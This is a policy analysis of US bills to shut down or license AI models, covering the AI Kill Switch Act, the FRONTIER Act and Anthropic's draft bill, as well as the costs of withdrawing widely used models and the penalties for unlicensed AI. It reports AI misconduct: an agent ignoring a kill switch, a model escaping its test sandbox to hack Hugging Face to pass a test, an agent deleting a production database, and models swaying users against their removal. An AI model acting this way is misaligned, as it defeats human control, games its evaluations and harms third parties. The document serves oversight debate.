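Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on July 23. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down a model. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days.

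This requirement is sensible even for a company that expects never to use its kill switch, because a developer should find out whether the switch works before an emergency. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, one of OpenAI's agents failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several other safeguards, and people had to stop it manually.

In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu writes that the bill would restrict a model first and shut it down only "when nothing less will do". He argues that the June 12 order proves the need for this, because officials had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill's graduated measures resemble those O'Brien and colleagues propose, ranging from slowing a model down or disabling one capability to suspending it or shutting it down. They also include moving operations that depend on the model to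 a backup system or an earlier version.

The wording is weaker than Lieu's description. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring these measures when it wrote its rules, but could decide not to. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An emergency order would have to be "proportionate", but the Secretary wouldn't need to try a milder measure first.

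#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would qualify, if it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- the model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, which causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
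- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- it causes a "loss-of-control scenario", which means pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The last category has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover small accidents. Lieu mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April, apparently to fix a problem with login credentials. If that agent ran on a large enough model, an official could call this a loss of control and order restrictions on the model for all its users. The order would have to be proportionate, but the official would have a lot of discretion in judging what is proportionate.

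Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks the government is more likely to misuse the power than to use it successfully. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and warns that a power to shut down communications technology threatens free speech. Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly for that reason. Lieu could reply that the government has already shut down a model without such a law. But his bill would add a new power without changing the export-control power, whereas the FRONTIER Act would at least try to close off other routes to a shutdown.

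Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. That could happen, because a company could have an excellent off switch and still be careless about containing its models. But his objection depends on competition otherwise producing good containment, and the Hugging Face breach happened without any such law.

#### Developers that only release weights

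The bill applies to a company that meets all of these conditions:

1. It operates an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, or a product containing one.
2. It offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism".
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

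A developer that only posts a model's weights probably isn't covered, because it may not operate the model for anyone, a download page isn't much like a hosted service, and free downloads bring in no direct revenue. A cloud company that sells access to the same model could be covered, but only if it earns enough.

Homeland Security could change this, because the bill requires it to update the definition within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how developers make weights available. The department could then make the developer of an open-weight model keep a shutdown capability, but this would have little effect unless Congress also required a hardware lock or restricted the release of weights.

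The revenue condition may also exclude new hosted models. If "the technology" means one particular model, even a successful one has no revenue from the year before its release. Congress probably meant to count a company's revenue from all its large models, and should make that clear.

### The bills and the Fable 5 jailbreak

When officials ordered restrictions on Fable 5, nobody had reported an attack that used the jailbreak. Homeland Security couldn't have ordered a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the model hadn't killed anyone, hidden anything or sabotaged a shutdown. An official might argue that a jailbroken model has altered its own safety restrictions without permission, which the bill lists as an example of losing control. But the model did what a user asked, and the evidence came from Amazon's researchers, whose work looks like the testing that the bill excludes.

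Lieu cites the June episode as an argument for his bill and says the power covers a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the bill's text requires an incident first. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an order issued after the incident would come too late to prevent it. The bill already uses "credible risk" as the trigger for the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare. Congress could use the same trigger for orders, with a threshold of harm high enough to prevent abuse.

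The FRONTIER Act might have allowed much the same shutdown. Officials who believed the jailbreak gave the public Mythos-level hacking abilities could have written a preliminary determination that it created a risk of $1 billion in damage. The controls lasted 18 days, which would have fit within a 45-day provisional order. But Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, offer Anthropic time to repair the model or explain in writing why he couldn't, and state what would end the order.

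It is unclear whether Anthropic's main defense, that other models could find the same flaws, would have worked under the bill. The bill counts help with a cyberweapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and help that a rival's public model can give is arguably publicly available. But a separate exception, for information that people can already get elsewhere, doesn't count other AI models as a source. That exclusion seems designed to stop developers from excusing their own models by pointing to others. A court would have to decide how the two provisions fit together.

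### The bills and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a cybersecurity task in a sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Lieu, the model decided that the quickest way to pass was to find the answers online. It escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, taking tens of thousands of actions. OpenAI's researchers later found that several agents had been sharing vulnerabilities and strategies.

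Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to companies that offer the technology to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this is a problem because the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

It is debatable whether the testing exclusion applies. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's. On that reading, the exclusion ended when the model escaped. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI could argue that its test was still running. Congress could settle the question by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

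It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was covered for the unreleased model. It would be covered if the conditions about customers and revenue apply to its large models as a group, but not if each model must meet them separately.

It is also unclear whether the model pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI had prompted it to attempt advanced hacking, and it was trying to pass the test. Thierer told Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI intended the goal but not the method, and the bill's definition of losing control mentions only goals. The definition's examples, such as subverting a monitoring system, may cover some of what happened, but a bill inspired by this breach should clearly cover it.

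The FRONTIER Act handles unreleased models better because its orders can restrict development and internal use. It also lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escape from a developer's control. The Secretary would still have to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach itself may not have come close to that threshold, but the Secretary could argue that agents able to break into one major company could cause far more harm next time. An order could then have stopped further tests until OpenAI improved its containment.

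Neither bill would have prevented the first attack, because the government could not have ordered a halt before learning of it. Preventing such an attack requires rules on how developers test dangerous models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add this kind of language to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee consider it in September.

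### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own bill among lawmakers. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to bring its evidence to a federal district judge in Washington, who could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The News International reports that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

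Under this draft, Commerce would have had to show a judge why Fable 5 was so dangerous before shutting it down. That would have been an improvement, since the government has never published its tests. But going to a judge could delay a shutdown, especially if the evidence is classified or the judge needs time to understand it.

Reporters objected that the thresholds are high and that a company is helping to write the rules for its own industry. The second concern is reasonable because, after its experience in June, Anthropic would benefit from making shutdowns harder. But the thresholds alone don't show that it wrote the draft to suit itself, since the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers and, according to The News International, California's frontier-model law has a similar provision.

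Independent organizations from a Commerce Department registry would evaluate developers and report imminent threats within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that wanted to be hired again might still hesitate to report a customer. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the evaluator and charging the developer a fee.

### Other proposals in Congress

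Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks. The News International mentions the bill but does not describe who could stop a model or when, so it is hard to compare with the others.

The American AI Security Act is closer to a license. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before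 release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

This review could catch a dangerous model while the developer still controlled every copy, which matters most for open weights. It would help less with a fault discovered after release. A jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 wouldn't by itself restart the review, though a substantial repair might.

Some members of Congress want broader bans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems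 without authorization and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting any one of these were enough, the models that broke into Hugging Face might already qualify. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would ban self-improving models until the government has put safeguards in place.

### Prospects for the bills

The Kill Switch Act is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair in November, which should help him if he has to reintroduce the act in the next Congress. The American AI Security Act has gone to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Anthropic's proposal and the Senate draft don't appear to have been formally introduced.

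The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but Trahan is rewriting it. On November 19 she released a summary of a version that would leave stronger state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text wasn't yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

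Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes both.

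## Why a widely used model is hard to withdraw

A law can give officials the power to stop a model, but they also have to be willing to use it. Stopping a model that millions of people rely on would hurt many who have done nothing wrong. The longer they have relied on it, the harder it is for them to switch.

### How people come to depend on a model

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer complaints. An employee notices that the model mistakes sarcasm for praise and adds a sentence to the prompt to prevent it. After a year of such fixes, the prompt is several pages long, and much of it corrects quirks that another model wouldn't have. The company's automated tests may also be specific to the model if they compare new answers with its earlier ones. A replacement could fail these tests by giving a better answer in a different format, so the company would have to rewrite them before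 using them to check it.

A company that has fine-tuned the withdrawn model must repeat that training on the replacement, which is possible only if it kept the examples. Replacing the model in an agent takes more work. For example, an agent that issues refunds has permission to move money, and a sensible company would watch how the new model uses that permission before leaving it unsupervised.

Workers also get out of practice at tasks the model does for them, and companies stop hiring people who can do them. When the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's Claude models in March 2026, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One official called the change wasteful, but the staff still knew how to do the work. An insurer that had replaced most of its claims clerks with a model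 wouldn't have enough people to go back to processing claims by hand.

Low introductory prices encourage dependence. US agencies could get Claude for $1 per user until the end of October 2026, and Google was offering them Gemini for 47 cents per agency. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* describes agencies that depended on these promotional prices and were waiting anxiously for new terms.

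Some organizations don't know which models they depend on. A hospital might unknowingly buy transcription, billing and appointment software from three vendors that all rent the same model. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who advises government contractors, said most vendors would find it "really hard" to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain (Financial Express, *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*).

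### Losing one model or a whole supplier

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's customers could keep using its other models under the same contracts and security approvals. A customer that loses access to all of a supplier's models also loses the older ones it could have fallen back on, and any tools built around them, such as Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. It has to negotiate a contract with a new supplier and check how that supplier handles its data. A government customer may also have to get the new system certified.

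Revoking a company's license therefore does much more damage than revoking the license for one of its models. A regulator should do it only when the company itself is the problem, for example because it lies about its tests.

The loss of a large supplier could also strain its competitors. If half its customers moved to one rival in an afternoon, the rival might not have enough chips to serve them. A customer's fallback plan could work in a rehearsal and then fail in an emergency because too many other customers had the same plan.

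Fable 5 was suspended three days after its release, so the case shows little about what happens when customers depend on a model. Italy's ChatGPT ban, the retirement of GPT-4o and the US government's removal of Claude are more informative, though each has limits as evidence.

### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT from April 1, 2023 until late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study what happens when programmers suddenly lose the chatbot. They collected the public activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy to roughly cancel out anything that affected all four countries, such as the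 approach of Easter.

The ban had no significant effect on total output. For the first two working days, less experienced users (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely than before to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain in output then shrank. These users may have done better because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they couldn't recognize as faulty. But the ban also made Italian users about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request) on a given day, although they rarely did so even before the ban.

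*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the research, reported a more alarming result. It studied about 8,000 users and found that programmers who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely to publish a new software release in the first two working days, after which their output returned to normal. Other measures of output didn't change significantly, and the 2024 paper replaced this version, so the 50% figure is poor evidence of a general fall in productivity.

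Italians also had ways around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, kept working, and Kreitmeir and Raschky say Claude and Google's Bard did too. ChatGPT was only four months old, and most people used it by typing into a chat window. The study shows that programmers can lose a new tool for a few days with little harm when they have others, but it can't show what would happen to a company whose agents had been running its accounts for two years.

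### Removing GPT-4o twice

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. This happened even though GPT-5 was newer, came from the same company and was available in the same app.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. About 13% described some dependence on GPT-4o for work, 27% described emotional attachment, and 6% described both. One person who used the model as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Others wrote about it as a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some users were upset but not how common those feelings were.

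OpenAI's next attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. On January 29, 2026, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back the previous August partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by January only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

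The extra six months and the notice probably helped. But GPT-4o was no longer the default and free users couldn't choose it, so the 0.1% doesn't mean that everyone else had moved on willingly. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a technical successor isn't always an adequate replacement. That seems right for the people who posted, though people who use a campaign's hashtag probably care more than the average user.

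Users' attachment to a model makes it harder for a regulator to withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond well to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. If a regulator wanted to withdraw a model because it made vulnerable people dependent, those people might defend it most strongly. A sudden withdrawal could harm them, so officials would have to take their distress seriously without treating their protests as evidence that the model was safe.

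### The federal phase-out of Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology "immediately", but gave the Defense Department and some others six months. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the company challenged in court. Although the order had nothing to do with a fault in the model, the phase-out tested how quickly a large organization can drop an AI supplier.

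Civilian agencies moved quickly, but at least one chose an outdated replacement. By the following Monday, the State Department was switching its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. OpenAI had removed that model from ChatGPT two weeks earlier because so few people still used it.

The Pentagon had more to replace. Claude was then the only frontier model on its classified networks, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. The Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, Palantir's Maven Smart System, used prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Claude Code. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping models takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely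 on them takes much longer. Certifying a replacement system can take longer still. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters it could take 12 to 18 months.

Some users also resisted. Military Times reported in March that some were stalling and others were preparing to return to Claude, because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle.

On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had moved about 90% of the work off Anthropic and would finish by the end of the month. He also said that everything on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That is hard to reconcile with *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Several people told the BBC that Claude was still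 part of Maven and that the department had used it in operations against Iran as recently as around the last week of September. On October 5, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The phase-out therefore took just over seven months and missed its deadline by more than a month. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said afterward that the change hadn't hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but his company sells Maven to the Pentagon, so he had an incentive to say that.

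Seven months may overstate the technical difficulty, since some staff were stalling and a war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. But Claude also kept working while engineers replaced it. If a regulator had shut the model down overnight in an emergency, the Pentagon would have had to do without it until a replacement was ready.

Civilian agencies have since gone back to Anthropic. On October 27, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the government, announced a new deal with a 40% discount. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) adds that the Department of Health and Human Services, which had dropped Claude in March, planned to buy it again without inviting competing bids. Anthropic claims that use by civilian federal agencies grew about twentyfold in a year, but nobody has independently verified this. Price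 may explain some of the return to Claude, but the agencies apparently didn't think the alternatives were good enough to stay with.

### Whether a threat to suspend stays credible

The threat of suspension makes a developer careful only if the developer believes the regulator would carry it out. As more people use a model, suspending it disrupts more businesses and angers more voters, so officials become less willing to act. A developer that understands this has less reason to obey the rules. It also has a reason to spread its model as widely as possible before anyone discovers a serious fault. Governments had a similar problem in 2008 with banks they considered too big to fail.

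The evidence fits this argument but doesn't prove it. OpenAI gave in to its users within days, and the Pentagon kept using a supplier it had declared a security risk. But neither was a regulator responding to an urgent danger, and the government did shut down Fable 5.

The argument also assumes that disruption grows faster than harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100,000 businesses use a model and each would lose $500 a day without it, for a total of $50 million a day. Suspending the model would prevent $20 million of damage that criminals do with it each day. If a fallback model were ready, businesses would lose only $100 a day each, or $10 million in total, but criminals could use the fallback too and would still do $5 million of damage a day.

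| Per day | No fallback | Fallback ready |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $20 million | $15 million |
| Disruption | $50 million | $10 million |
| Net effect of suspending | $30 million loss | $5 million gain |

The fallback makes suspension worthwhile, even though the fallback model is partly open to the same abuse. But it matters whether businesses are ready to switch. If every business first had to spend $2,000 rewriting prompts and tests, switching would cost $200 million, and the suspension would have to last 40 days before its benefits covered that cost. There would be no such delay if businesses had done this work in advance.

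A year earlier, when only 20,000 businesses used the model, suspending it without a fallback would have caused $10 million of disruption a day. If the same criminals were already doing $20 million of damage a day, suspension would have been worthwhile then, and growth took away the regulator's threat. But if the damage had grown in proportion to use, it would have been only $4 million a day in the earlier year, and suspension would have been a bad idea in both years. A growing model therefore becomes harder to suspend mainly when a few users cause most of the harm, or when each customer comes to depend on it more deeply.

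Even heavy disruption may be worth accepting to prevent a possible catastrophe. A 1-in-10,000 chance each day of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $100 million a day, twice the cost of the disruption without a fallback. But nobody can measure such a probability with much confidence, so officials under pressure will be tempted to give more weight to the losses that businesses can count and report each day.

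### How good the substitutes are

Several companies sell models of similar ability, and customers switch between them all the time. For much office work, this is a good reason to doubt that any single model is too important to suspend. A law firm that uses a model to summarize emails can change suppliers in a day and will probably notice little difference. The argument is weaker where a mistake could be serious or a new system needs official approval.

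Defense is the only critical field with a real test. Michael told reporters that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. If he is right, the removal took seven months even though good substitutes existed. Competing models weren't much use on classified networks until the Pentagon had approved them. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems.

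The system people use to access a model can matter as much as the model itself. One official told Vincent that they could do as much work in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the Pentagon's general AI platform, which didn't let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email.

How quickly a hospital could replace a withdrawn model depends on the task. Staff could quickly move a program that drafts appointment letters to another model. A program that summarizes patients' records would take longer to move, because the new model might omit something the old one always mentioned, such as an allergy. The hospital would need to test the new model on its own records, and a rushed switch could be more dangerous than having doctors read the records themselves. Hospitals already have procedures for computer failures, but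 these suit an outage of hours better than one of months.

A power grid should be easier to protect from the loss of a model, for now. Operators must constantly match supply with demand, and they do this mainly with specialized control software. Losing a language model would slow their planning, maintenance and programming but shouldn't cause blackouts. This would change if utilities let agents operate equipment. That dependence is best prevented before a utility installs an agent, by requiring the utility to show that its staff can run the grid without one.

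### Preparing for a withdrawal

A regulator can reduce the disruption by withdrawing a model in stages. The best order depends on the danger. If strangers are misusing the model, the developer can cut off unidentified users first and hospitals last. The Pentagon, however, claimed that the supplier itself was the threat, so its removal memo gave priority to the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense.

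Withdrawing a model in stages also leaves some of the danger in place, so it suits a fault that does gradual harm, such as a tendency to flatter users, much better than one that already lets attackers break into computers.

Notice gives customers time to test a replacement. Two weeks' notice was enough for the second removal of GPT-4o, but users had already had six months to prepare. Too much notice can weaken an order, as when Pentagon staff waited for the dispute to end instead of moving their work. Interim deadlines would help, such as 30 days to name a replacement and 90 to finish testing it. In an emergency there may be no time for notice, so critical users need to have prepared already.

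Agencies that regulate hospitals, banks and utilities could require them to keep a fallback for important tasks. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. A useful fallback would come from a different supplier and regularly handle a small share of real work, so that staff find its faults before they need it. An older model from the same company costs less to maintain, but it would also become unavailable if the company lost its license. For some tasks, the safest fallback is a trained person with a checklist.

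These requirements cost money, and a small clinic may not be able to afford two suppliers. A regulator could reasonably limit the requirements to tasks where a week without the model would endanger people or stop an essential service.

Planning for the withdrawal of an AI model could follow the example of banking. Since the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the largest US banks have had to write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. European Union rules also require financial firms to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. For AI, both developers and customers would need plans. A developer would list its critical customers, the older models that could serve them, and the firm that could run those models if the developer couldn't (much as the government can run a nuclear plant after revoking its license).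 A customer would store its prompts, tests and training examples where another supplier could use them, and estimate how long a switch would take.

Plans like these are easy to write and then forget, so a regulator should ask for rehearsals in which a customer turns the model off for an afternoon and does the work another way. The results would also give officials better estimates of disruption than the warnings a developer gives after receiving a suspension order.

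Some users may still have no workable alternative and need an exemption. The Pentagon memo described in CBS News's *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical" work with no viable alternative. Applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only the department's chief information officer could approve it. Turner still expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

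Exemptions can reward bad planning, because a hospital that prepared a fallback loses the model while one that didn't keeps it. An exemption should expire once a competent organization would have had time to switch, and its holder should have to report progress before getting an extension. In the meantime, the developer could limit the holder to the tasks that justified the exemption and watch the account in case attackers take it over.

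## Penalties for running or distributing AI without a license

A license requirement means little unless developers expect some punishment for never applying or for running a model after losing their license. Most of the American bills rely on daily fines. These fines deter large companies less than they appear to, and a court order to stop and the threat of prison for executives are better deterrents. Fines do very little to deter people with no known address or no money.

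### Four offenses and what the government must prove

An offense is easier to prove if the government doesn't have to show what the defendant was thinking. Some laws punish the act alone. Others require negligence (the defendant should have known better) or recklessness (the defendant saw a serious risk and ignored it). Many American criminal laws punish only people who act "willfully", which usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a license, the Supreme Court held that the seller had to know he was breaking the law but didn't have to know about the licensing rule.

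#### Never obtaining a license

The government must prove that the model needed a license, that the defendant ran or released it, and that the defendant had no license. It can check the last point in its own files. It may be harder to prove that the model needed a license, because many bills define covered models by the computing power used to train them, and often only the developer has records of how much was used.

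The closest example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they joined a Department of Energy testing program and handed over whatever the department requested, including the weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum and no mention of knowledge or intent. The requirement isn't quite a license, since the department couldn't refuse a developer that cooperated.

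The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't specify who imposes the fine. It says a violator "shall be fined", which is common wording in criminal statutes. If a court treated the violation as a crime, it would probably require proof that the defendant knew the basic facts. The minimum fine could also be very harsh for small companies. The bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, so a ten-person company that reworked a large open-weight model and released it could owe at least $30 million after a month. A court might find that this violates the Constitution's ban on excessive fines.

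#### Continuing after revocation

This is the easiest of the four to prove, because the government has already told the holder to stop and can produce proof of delivery. The nearest equivalent in the current bills is defying an emergency order. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the civil penalty for this requires no proof of intent, and the developer couldn't argue in the penalty case that the Secretary should never have issued the final order. A prison sentence requires a willful violation, but anyone who willfully "directs, induces, or procures" one can also be imprisoned. An executive who told engineers to leave the model running could therefore go to prison.

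Under the AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception makes sense for a late report. Read literally, it would also excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired the switch within 30 days. Congress should limit the exception to paperwork and routine tests.

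#### Distributing weights without permission

To prove unlicensed distribution, the government must show that a file contains the restricted model, perhaps under another name, and that the defendant posted it. If the offense requires knowledge, the government must also show that the defendant knew what the file was.

Most of the bills target developers and would not cover an unrelated person who reposts a model's weights. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) is typical. Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it about two weeks before it lapsed at the end of that Congress. It would have let a new Under Secretary ban a model that posed serious weapons or hacking risks, and anyone who knowingly deployed a banned model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The bill defined deployment as something a developer does, so it would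 have covered someone who fine-tuned the model but probably not someone who only copied it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is broader. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that it would forbid acquiring or distributing superintelligent systems as well as building them, and that individuals outside any company could go to prison for reckless violations. Someone who reposted such a system could be found reckless without being certain what the file contained. Companies would also need government authorization to distribute other advanced models. It is less clear whether it would be a crime for an individual to repost one of those models after it lost its authorization.

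#### Supplying computing power

None of these bills specifically forbids renting chips to an unlicensed operator. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because an emergency order would bind a cloud firm that knew about it and helped the developer defy it. Federal law also treats anyone who knowingly helps with a crime as guilty of that crime. That rule applies only if the customer's conduct is a crime, and the Kill Switch Act provides only for fines.

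It is hard to prove that a cloud firm knowingly helped a customer break the law, because the firm often sees only that the customer has rented some chips. S. 5616 would have required cloud firms and sellers of advanced chips to collect each foreign customer's name, internet address, location and real owners, and to report suspicious customers. A firm could then be fined for failing to check, which is far easier to prove. But the checks would not have covered an American customer running a banned model.

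The PIRATE Act, a 2020 statute, lets the FCC fine anyone who willfully and knowingly allows pirate radio broadcasting, including a landlord. The FCC writes to the owners of buildings where it has traced a signal and gives them ten business days to respond. After that, a landlord can't plausibly claim ignorance. An AI regulator could send a cloud firm the same kind of notice, identifying the account and the model, and punish the firm if it kept supplying the customer.

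### The sanctions compared

| Law or bill | Money | Prison | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | At least $1 million a day | None | None stated |
| FRONTIER Act, for defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Up to 10 years | None for the civil penalty, willfulness for prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the emergency provisions | None | None, but culpability affects the amount |
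| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Fines, loss of assets and forced dissolution | Up to 20 years | Recklessness, for individuals |
| S. 5616 (2024, lapsed) | Up to $1 million a day | Up to 10 years | None for the fine, knowledge for prison |
| US export-control law | Civil: about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Criminal: up to $1 million | Up to 20 years | None for the civil penalty, willfulness for the crime |
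| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Intent or negligence |
| Atomic Energy Act, for running a reactor without a license | Civil: about $370,000 per violation per day | Up to 10 years, or life with intent to harm the United States | Willfulness for prison |
| Pirate radio | Up to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, before inflation adjustments | Up to 1 year for a first offense | Willfulness and knowledge |

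The FRONTIER Act has a separate fine of up to $1 million a day for the largest developers if they break the rules on outside assessments.

The daily fines proposed for AI are much larger than the nuclear ones, which partly reflects the companies' size.

Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the proposed 20-year penalty as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Twenty years is the maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons program. But the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for unlawfully making an atomic weapon, which is the most obvious comparison, so the proposed penalty is milder.

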